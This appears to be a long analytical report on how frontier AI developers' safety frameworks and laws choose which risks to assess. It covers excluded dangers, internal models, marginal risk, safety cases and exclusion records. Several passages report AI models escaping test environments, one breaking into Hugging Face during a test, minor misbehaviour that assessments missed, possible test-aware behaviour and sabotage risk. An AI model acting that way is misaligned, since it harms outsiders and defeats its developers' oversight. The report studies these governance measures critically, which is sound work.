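The first reason is a good one and bears on how likely the harm is. The second concerns only what OpenAI can find out. A nuclear explosion would clearly pass the severity test, and a company's lack of security clearances doesn't make one less likely. Governments do have the clearances, and OpenAI says it will consult American officials, but it is unclear whether any official has agreed to do the assessment that OpenAI can't.

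### What the 2026 rewrite has changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* traces the company's new measures to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. The company had not been monitoring that model because, its chief scientist said, it had underestimated what the model could do. Both events concern cyberattacks and containment, so neither gave OpenAI a particular reason to look again at persuasion.

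The rewrite has not yet changed the published list of dangers. In September OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing framework. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is arranged by stage, from research to public release. The April 2025 criteria are therefore still the ones outsiders can use to judge what OpenAI leaves out.

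### Four developers compared

The table sorts six dangers that recur in developers' frameworks and in the law: chemical and biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control of an AI system, and automated AI research. "Silently" means the document gives no reason for leaving out that particular danger. The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta describe their 2025 texts.

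| Developer and version | Tracked | Researched only | Excluded with a reason | Excluded silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; loss of control; automated AI research | None of the six | None of the six | Cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Nuclear and radiological weapons; several abilities that could lead to loss of control | Manipulation (as "persuasion") | None of the six |
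| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research | Loss of control | None of the six | None of the six |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | None of the six | None of the six | Nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation; loss of control; automated AI research |

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had dropped it from its own. A model reaches DeepMind's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The two companies have similar products and access to the same research but reached opposite decisions, so the decision depends heavily on how a company defines severe harm.

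A company may leave a danger out of one document without explanation and still address it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is meant for the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on social effects address other concerns. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports that will set out its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy doesn't explain why cyberattacks have no threshold, so readers have to look for the reason in those reports.

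Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It explains that AI systems are probably strongest in that field, that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers, and that AI research is "more tractable to assess".

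### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a wider comparison from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The assessors scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the process. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the document, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

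Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. On identifying risks, the median was 16 per cent, and a company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent. Most frameworks covered two to four kinds of danger. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, scored above 10 per cent for justifying what they left out.

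Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. This makes exclusions harder to correct, because a company that tests only for the dangers on its list probably won't come across new evidence about one it left out.

The percentages have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that a company may do more or less than its document promises, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could gain credit for giving a bad reason. The benchmark was an earlier proposal from SaferAI, and three of the people who wrote it also worked on the assessment, so a low score partly means that a company did not follow SaferAI's advice. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026,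 so the 34 per cent applies to a document no longer in force.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, is unusual in having openly rejected some of the dangers that other companies track. In its 2025 framework, it argued that research on whether language models increase biological and cyber threats was still immature. Studies tended to examine access to information and planning rather than the whole chain of steps an attacker would have to complete. Cohere concentrated on harms its customers might plausibly face or cause, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory decisions.

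Readers can check Cohere's reasoning, which most frameworks don't allow. Cohere was right that knowing a recipe is not the same as making a weapon. But when research is immature, a risk could be larger or smaller than it appears, which is a better reason to study the risk further than to exclude it. Cohere's reason can also go out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Cohere could still argue that its own models are much less capable, but it would need test results to show that.

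### What the law adds to the list

Companies no longer have complete freedom to choose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess for its most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

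California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk". The definition has three parts. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. This must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of the following:

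- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is missing from this list. The law also excludes information available in much the same form from sources other than an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model made no material contribution. The first exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The second covers some of the most dangerous possible uses, including lawful military ones.

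California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An incident that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but too small for OpenAI's. Some incidents might meet neither definition. For example, a criminal might use a model to attack hospital computers, supervise every step, and cause the deaths of 60 patients. That death toll is far below OpenAI's threshold, and the human supervision probably puts the attack outside California's definition. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks might still stop the criminal, because they depend on what the model can do, not on the number of victims. A company that tracked only what California requires would have less reason to build such safeguards.

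OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet these laws. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, all four of the European risks are on the list, so manipulation is back and nuclear weapons are no longer in a separate research category. The treatment of each has changed much less than the list:

- **Manipulation** has no capability tiers, whereas the other three categories have three each. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.
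- **Nuclear weapons** are part of a category whose upper tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation about classified information and physical barriers almost word for word.

OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because a propaganda campaign depends not only on persuasive text but also on accounts, audiences and distribution, which investigators can see only once people are using the model. But monitoring works only on models that the company runs itself, and OpenAI has published models that anyone can download. OpenAI also has no obvious way to detect a campaign that persuades people in private conversations, each of which looks harmless by itself.

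When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The law has therefore added two entries to OpenAI's public list, but not yet a pass-or-fail test for either. Anthropic doesn't try to match the legal definitions in its main policy and deals with them in separate documents.

### Should a framework cover only the worst harms?

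Developers defend short lists by arguing that attention is limited. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Haddon-Cave's complaint that trivial hazards hid the fatal ones in military safety cases supports this argument. If a framework tracked forty dangers, staff might come to treat it as a form to fill in without thinking.

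Catastrophes also deserve special treatment because they may come without warning, which expected deaths don't capture. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people kills 10 people a year on average, while one that kills a single person in each of 500 incidents a year kills 500. But people can notice the second danger, study it and correct it, and they may not be able to do that with the first before it kills thousands. A separate policy for catastrophes makes sense, provided that somebody actually deals with the other dangers.

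That condition is the weak part of the defence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in China, finds that the most pressing current concerns are criminal misuse, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems. These have already done considerable harm, whereas the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Frontier frameworks cover some criminal misuse but little of the rest. (The same report leaves out military AI and says so openly, but the only reason it gives is its research focus, which amounts to saying that the subject is out of scope.)

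Critics' more serious objection is that some dangers are left out because they are hard to measure, not because they are small. The documents partly support this. OpenAI decided to track a danger only if it can be measured, took nuclear weapons off its tracked list partly because it couldn't study them fully, and has set no tiers for manipulation. Anthropic chose to evaluate AI research partly because other fields are harder to assess. A developer that selects dangers this way will tend to have good evidence about everything on its list, which may make its models look safer than they are.

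Developers can rightly reply that a threshold nobody can measure is useless. If OpenAI promised to stop at a "dangerous" level of persuasion but had no way to recognise that level, nobody could show that it had broken the promise, and an invented number might give false comfort. A company that can't measure a danger can't sensibly tie a release to a test score for it, but it can still keep the danger on its list, and the difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to stop watching it.

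To track persuasion, OpenAI could run the same experiment on every major model and publish the results without setting a threshold. If 1,000 people discussed a political question with each model, and their answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the company would usually detect a 3-point difference between two models. It would not know how many deaths or lost elections that difference would cause. But if a new model shifted people's answers by 12 points and the previous one had shifted them by 4, OpenAI would have a reason to reconsider its 2025 decision before releasing the new model.

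## Which models, stages and comparisons limit frontier AI risk assessments

A developer can list a danger and still not assess it. It may leave a model out, assess models only just before release, or count only the risk beyond what other companies' models already pose. For example, if OpenAI ran an experiment on every model before release, the experiment would not cover a model that only its own staff use.

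### Which models the reports cover

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the company has released to the public by a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model that the company has deployed only internally, for its own staff, has to meet two conditions:

1. It could pose risks from automated research or from "high-stakes misalignment", which here means an AI system carrying out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
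2. Those risks significantly exceed the risks of the models in an earlier report.

Anthropic will always include a model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A new analysis adds little when a model is no more dangerous than one Anthropic has already analysed. But the test for internal models does not cover weapons. If a new internal model gave much better help with biological weapons but was no better at sabotage or research, Anthropic could leave it out of its reports until it released the model. Far fewer people can misuse an internal model than a released one, but not all of them are employees. The contractors who exploited an access key in 2026 could reach models without the filters on biological requests.

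Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets a similar test. Staff may already be using the model by then. If they started on 1 March and the company made its determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due by 31 May, after three months of use. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to deploy the model internally still looks reasonable.

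OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers "frontier models" as defined in California's SB 53 and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" as defined in the EU AI Act. Both definitions depend largely on how much computation went into training. OpenAI applies its risk processes to the covered models it has released to outside users. It also applies them to some models that only its staff use, without specifying which, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 is broader, since it requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumventing oversight as one example.

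OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from a model's development and storage. The framework can therefore cover a risk but not the model that poses it. OpenAI says assessment "may" take place during development, but does not commit to it. The company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal definitions and may cover some of these cases.

| Model | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
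|---|---|---|
| Released to the public | Covered | Covered if it meets a legal definition |
| Used by staff for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Covered | In some cases, for circumventing oversight only |
| Used by staff and no riskier than earlier models | Not required | In some cases, for circumventing oversight only |
| In training or under test | Not required unless it counts as internally deployed | Not covered unless it counts as internally deployed |

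Neither company defines when a model under test counts as internally deployed, so the last row depends on how each uses the phrase.

### Arguments about release

The first papers on safety cases for frontier AI were mostly about whether to release a model. They borrowed the idea from industries where a safety case covers a given use in a given setting, and the obvious equivalent for an AI model was a particular deployment. Clymer and colleagues (2024) focused on deployment decisions, though they said developers could adapt their method to decisions about continuing to train. Buhl and colleagues went further in principle in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They wanted developers to be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop or deploy, and they counted design and training as development.

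Risk assessments concentrated on release for practical reasons. Developers can test a finished model, most of the users who might misuse it get access only at release, and release is a single decision that somebody can block. Companies' own rules also emphasized release. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached a High threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but it required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risks during development only at the Critical threshold.

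In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to safety cases that start at release, arguing that a case should cover a system's whole life. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. A case that starts at release shows only that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour in a finished model and found none.

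They sketch an alternative in GSN whose top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument beneath it groups the controls on each hazard by whether they apply during development, during deployment or after deployment. For example, a developer might change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Before training, managers might also consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

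The criticism fits most of the papers they discuss, although they concede that some mention development briefly. Their comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because engineers can predict a good deal about a wing from its design, while AI developers cannot yet predict much of a model's behaviour from how they trained it. Safety arguments for AI therefore have to rely more on tests.

Feakins and colleagues want evidence from development mainly to support the claim that the released model is safe, but development can also harm outsiders directly. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models it was testing internally reached another company's systems in July 2026. Even a perfect argument for release would not have covered this harm, because it happened before the release decision. Aviation authorities address the same problem with special permits for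 test flights, which can restrict where the aircraft flies and who is on board.

Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers normally start work at the beginning of development. A developer also controls the environment in which it tests its models, so by the usual rule that environment belongs inside the system boundary. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar reason for new practices: risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

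### Safety cases for training

Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. In August it extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models, so the narrower scope had saved it a lot of money.

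On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The documentation should explain how training discourages bad behaviour, how the test environment contains the model, and how monitoring catches what those measures miss. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI plans to pause every run that depends on it.

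That last measure is valuable because it links a run to the assumptions behind it. But the guidelines start from training runs, and the July incident happened in a test. A company with an excellent safety case for training a model could still need another for the evaluations it runs afterwards. The company also has to decide which runs are large enough to count as "frontier".

In November, OpenAI set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a review before it moves from one to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the staff's judgement another 30, so a model might act for an hour before anyone gives that order. If monitoring detects that a model in training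 has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, without waiting for an order.

Adding development to the scope still leaves out some dangers. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal a company's research methods even if the company never built a dangerous model. He also worries that if a bad result can halt development, companies will avoid the tests most likely to produce one. Reviewers could reduce that incentive by judging a developer on how well it contained a test, regardless of what the model tried to do.

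### The research exemptions in the AI Act

The EU AI Act limits its scope partly by stage of development. Article 2 exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

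The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the research exemption puts tests like those of July beyond the Act's reach. They have a good argument, since the exemption explicitly covers testing. The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not do much to help those who argue that the Act applies. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which hardly describes a model that gets out of a simulation by itself.

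Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. These provisions would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

One way to reconcile the articles is to hold that a company that puts a model on the market must also have managed the risks of developing it. This is a sensible reading, but it has an awkward result. A company could test its most dangerous model, decide against releasing it, and have no duty under the Act for what happened in the test. (Other law, including the law on computer crime, would still apply.)

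The Commission had not settled the question by early December 2026. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

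### Counting only the added risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Suppose ten developers each run a model that has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent per year

If one developer stopped, the total risk would fall to about 8.6 per cent. Each of the ten can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point, and that most of the risk would remain if it stopped. If they all continue for this reason, nobody addresses the total risk of 9.6 per cent.

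Marginal figures are even more misleading when one model can replace another. Suppose ten chatbots would give an attacker the same help. Withdrawing one would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the other nine, so the marginal risk of each chatbot is zero. But withdrawing all ten would prevent every attack that depended on them.

The baseline can also rise with each release. If each new release may add up to 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing risk with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

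#### Anthropic's case for using it

Anthropic's previous policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, which a pause by one careful company might not reduce. A company that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

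The policy restricts how the company can use this argument. Risk Reports must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own marginal contribution is small. It has further duties if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. It must then disclose:

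- what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards compared with its own;
- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors, must explicitly approve it too. Anthropic will not use the marginal risk argument if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In that case, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost the lead.

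#### Objections

The argument from marginal risk works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If ordinary customers switch from a careless company's model to a careful one's, there should be fewer accidents, and the careful company's marginal risk could be negative. But somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model, so a well-guarded competitor won't draw that person away from it.

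Anthropic describes the risks from other companies' systems as "unavoidably posed", which is true only from the viewpoint of a single company. The other companies could avoid posing these risks, and may be making the same argument about Anthropic. A comparison that takes competitors' behaviour as given also ignores that a release can push them to release sooner.

The extra duties depend on Anthropic's own judgement of whether the industry-wide risk is "high" and whether marginal risk played a "major role". Comparing its risks with those of competitors is also hard. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its related promises to respond to competitors' safety measures apply. Board approval makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, but the board has no better access to competitors' models than the staff do.

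### The five questions applied

The test for a justified exclusion gives different results for an exclusion of each kind:

| Question | An internal model no riskier than earlier ones | Harm during tests, in a release-only case | Risk that other developers pose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard named? | Only by a general rule | Often not | Yes, if Anthropic's extra disclosures apply |
| Is there a reason? | An earlier report analysed similar risks | The test environment should contain the model | Pausing alone might not reduce the total |
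| Is the condition enforced or monitored? | Yes, if the company keeps testing the model | Not in all of OpenAI's runs before August 2026 | Only partly, because one company can't inspect the others' models |
| Has someone able to manage the hazard accepted it? | Yes, the company's own leaders | Only if the developer covers tests elsewhere | No, since no company controls the total |
| Does the headline claim carry the condition? | Only if it gives the models and date it covers | "Safe to release" does, but "safe" does not | Only if it gives the total as well |

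Leaving out the internal model is the easiest exclusion to defend, because Anthropic controls the model and can check whether it is still no riskier than the models in earlier reports. Publishing that comparison would make the exclusion even easier to defend. If a safety case covers only release, the developer can fix it by writing a separate argument for its tests, as OpenAI has begun to do for training.

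A developer can't fix the marginal-risk exclusion alone, because reducing the total risk would take an agreement among the ten developers or a regulator with authority over all of them. Until then, each developer can at least state both the risk its model adds and the total, as in "Our model adds about 0.9 percentage points to a yearly risk of 9.6 per cent". Saying only "our model adds little risk" leaves out the total that readers are exposed to.

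## Recording, disclosing and reviewing exclusions and assumptions

An author can put an exclusion in writing and still leave most readers unaware of it. The maker of the insulin pump, for example, could place the U200 exclusion in any of these:

| Place | What the safety case contains | Why readers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Insulin" means insulin of U100 strength | Every later sentence about insulin leaves out U200 without mentioning it |
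| Context element | Staff use the pump according to its instructions | The instructions forbid U200, but the diagram doesn't |
| Footnote | Assumes correct reservoir contents | A note on page 31 limits a claim on page 2 |
| Referenced document | See the labelling specification, latest issue | The exclusion is in a file that another team controls |
| Summary | The pump is acceptably safe | The condition appears only in the body |

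A careful reader could find the definition, the context element and the footnote. A referenced document is riskier because the labelling team can change it without telling the people who maintain the safety case. If the team later permits U200 for one export market, the safety case will cover a use that nobody has analysed, even though its own text has not changed. A summary that omits the condition probably misleads the most people, since many read only the summary.

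Authors can put exclusions in definitions and footnotes in good faith, because these also make a document easier to read. But several of them together can make an exclusion hard to notice. Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025, for example, combined a broad definition with a footnote.

### A headline that carries its exclusions

Suppose the company with 1,000 automated taxis announces:

> Testing shows that our automated taxis are safe.

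Its safety case supports a much narrower claim, which the company could put like this:

> Our taxis are acceptably safe on mapped city streets in dry weather or light rain. We have not shown that they can drive safely in heavy rain, snow or fog. The fleet encounters heavy rain about 20 times a day, and each time the taxis must detect it and stop. We assume that nobody has tampered with their software, and a separate security case supports this assumption.

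This takes fewer than 70 words. It gives a rate for heavy rain because readers could not otherwise tell whether the exclusion matters daily or once a decade. The company could list trams, motorways and roadworks on the next page. A reasonable rule is to put an exclusion in the headline if knowing about it would change a reader's decision, such as a city official's decision on whether to let the taxis operate through the winter.

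### What authors have to write down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets an author state an assumption without evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains GSN, is stricter in its general *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), where it advises authors to assert something without evidence only if they are sure that practitioners in the field would find it self-evident. "The reservoir contains U100 insulin" fails this test because ward nurses know that a pharmacy can send the wrong strength.

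An author can also turn an assumption into a claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "threat modeling is sufficient" as one of its eight numbered claims about misaligned AI. The GSN standard's sample assumption about credible hazards makes a similar point, but a reviewer can ask for evidence for a claim, and the author can't refuse by calling it an assumption.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also wants a safety case to state its scope and boundary, its assumptions about use and management, any deficiencies, and the limits of its validity. Readers should be able to trace each assumption to a controlled version of its source. If the pump's safety case cited issue 4 of the labelling specification, anyone comparing that issue with issue 5 would notice the export change. If evidence comes from a setting other than the one in the claim, the author should justify the difference.

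This guidance has no legal force, but some regulators impose similar duties. ONR expects a nuclear safety case to identify where it is optimistic or uncertain, and how much that matters. The European railway regulation requires the hazard record to include the assumptions about the system and who is in charge of controlling each hazard. A company that transfers a hazard to another party can't record it as controlled until that party has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. I think this last rule is the most useful, because it prevents a company from closing a hazard just by transferring it.

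### One complete exclusion record

The pump maker could bring all this together in a single record. The people, dates and figures here are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A nurse loads U200 insulin, and the patient gets twice the programmed dose |
| Exclusion | Assumption A4: the reservoir contains U100 insulin |
| Claims that depend on it | Dose accuracy; overall safety on adult wards |
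| Reason | The U200 package insert forbids use in pumps, and the hospital can keep U200 off these wards |
| Evidence | An audit of 6,000 cartridges delivered to the wards found no U200 |
| Owner | The manufacturer's head of device safety |
| Accepted by | The hospital's chief pharmacist, who controls the stock, on 3 March 2026 |
| Monitoring signal | Nurses scan each cartridge before loading it; the hospital counts U200 scans and skipped scans |
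| Expiry | 3 March 2027, unless both parties renew the record |
| Review trigger | Any U200 scan; more than 1 per cent of scans skipped; a new supplier or type of cartridge |

The audit cannot rule out a low rate of errors. If a check of *n* items finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 6,000 cartridges, that is about 1 in 2,000. If nurses load 40 cartridges a day, a U200 cartridge could still reach the wards every 50 days on average, so the manufacturer needs the scans as well as the audit.

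The expiry date makes both parties review the agreement even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. By then the chief pharmacist may have left, and the successor may never have heard of it.

AI developers have begun to record something like the review trigger. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold", with input from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. One such condition might be a better way to draw out a model's full abilities, since OpenAI treats a one-time test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. The commitment is a good one, but recording a condition does not ensure that it is published or that someone is assigned to watch for it.

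An exclusion can also expire when the product changes, rather than on a date. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low, and that this also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. An exclusion defined by scope suits a company that releases models every few months, provided somebody checks each new model against that scope.

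### Reviewing with "unless"

Reviewers can test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are doubts about a claim, often phrased with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose battery has enough charge to complete the flight, *unless* the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The safety case's author might answer with calibration records, add a second monitor, or narrow the claim. If none of these is possible, the author should record the doubt as unresolved. Version 3 of the GSN standard lets reviewers draw such challenges on the diagram.

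An author can easily use an exclusion to dismiss a defeater. If a reviewer writes "unless the reservoir contains U200", the author can reply that the claim covers only U100. The reviewer should therefore challenge the assumption, or the headline the hospital will read.

To build a checklist of defeaters, Gohar and colleagues searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 with publicly available safety arguments. Many contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. Including their own work on drones, the team had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters, and the team refined the labels into seven categories: logical fallacies, contextual defeaters, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, deliberate attack, and uncertainty.

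Contextual defeaters are the most relevant to exclusions. They arise when a system's predefined standards or assumptions don't hold where people use it. The causes include faults, human error, wrong configuration, failed monitoring and the environment, such as wind that drains a drone's battery faster than expected. A reviewer who checked the insulin pump against these causes would probably think of the wrong cartridge when considering human error. Gohar and colleagues also warn that safety cases often contain implicit assumptions, which can create false confidence if reviewers overlook them.

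Six arguments are a small basis for a general taxonomy, and the researchers acknowledge that its categories overlap and may steer reviewers towards familiar problems. It also covers 18 kinds of logical fallacy but only one kind of deliberate attack. They tried it on a safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left studies with other users for later. The taxonomy is therefore a useful list of prompts, but there is no evidence yet that reviewers who use it find more problems.

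Language models might speed up the search. Gohar and colleagues describe earlier studies of this as promising, but report that the tools concentrated on particular types of defeater and sometimes made things up. A company could test a tool by deleting 20 known assumptions from an old safety case and using the tool to look for them. If it recovered 12 but also produced 180 useless suggestions, reviewers would have to read 16 suggestions for every good one. That effort might be worthwhile for a reactor but not for a minor software update.

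Anthropic's August report contains about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may well include doubts that the developers missed, but it can't count as independent because it comes from the system being assessed.

### When operating data contradict an assumption

Suppose the pump maker can tolerate U200 in at most 1 load out of 10,000. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 30,000 loads without a U200 cartridge. At 40 loads a day, one hospital would take more than two years to record that many. Ten hospitals loading at that rate could do it in 75 days if they pooled their records.

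A false assumption can show up much sooner. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding two or more U200 cartridges in the first 1,000 loads would be only about 1 in 200, so finding two would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. Finding one would be weaker evidence, since the chance of that is about 1 in 10, but it should still trigger a review because staff can find out how that cartridge got there.

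Once the assumption has failed, the hospital and the manufacturer have several things to do:

1. The hospital removes any U200 from the wards and checks every pump in use.
2. The manufacturer warns other hospitals that rely on the same assumption.
3. It finds every claim that depends on the assumption and marks those claims as unsupported.
4. It restores the condition, changes the pump so that U200 cartridges no longer fit, or withdraws the claims.
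5. It collects new evidence before using the claims again.

Retraining only the nurse involved and treating the event as a one-off can leave a faulty assumption in place. After the Lion Air crash cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, airlines kept flying the 737 MAX, and a second one crashed within five months.

A lack of reported problems is harder to interpret. If nurses skip scans mainly when they are busy, they may skip the loads most likely to be wrong. A similar problem arises with AI models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are good evidence against dangers that would be obvious in ordinary use, but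 much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage.

METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. This was direct evidence against assuming that the assessment catches everything. METR recommended further work on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Anthropic's redaction rules

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report. It can redact material for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so if the public version is misleading, many people inside the company can object.

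The policy requires a full external review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Most readers would not guess from the words "highly capable" that this definition excludes a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but fell short of that threshold. The policy would not require a full external review of the report on such a model, however much of it the company withheld.

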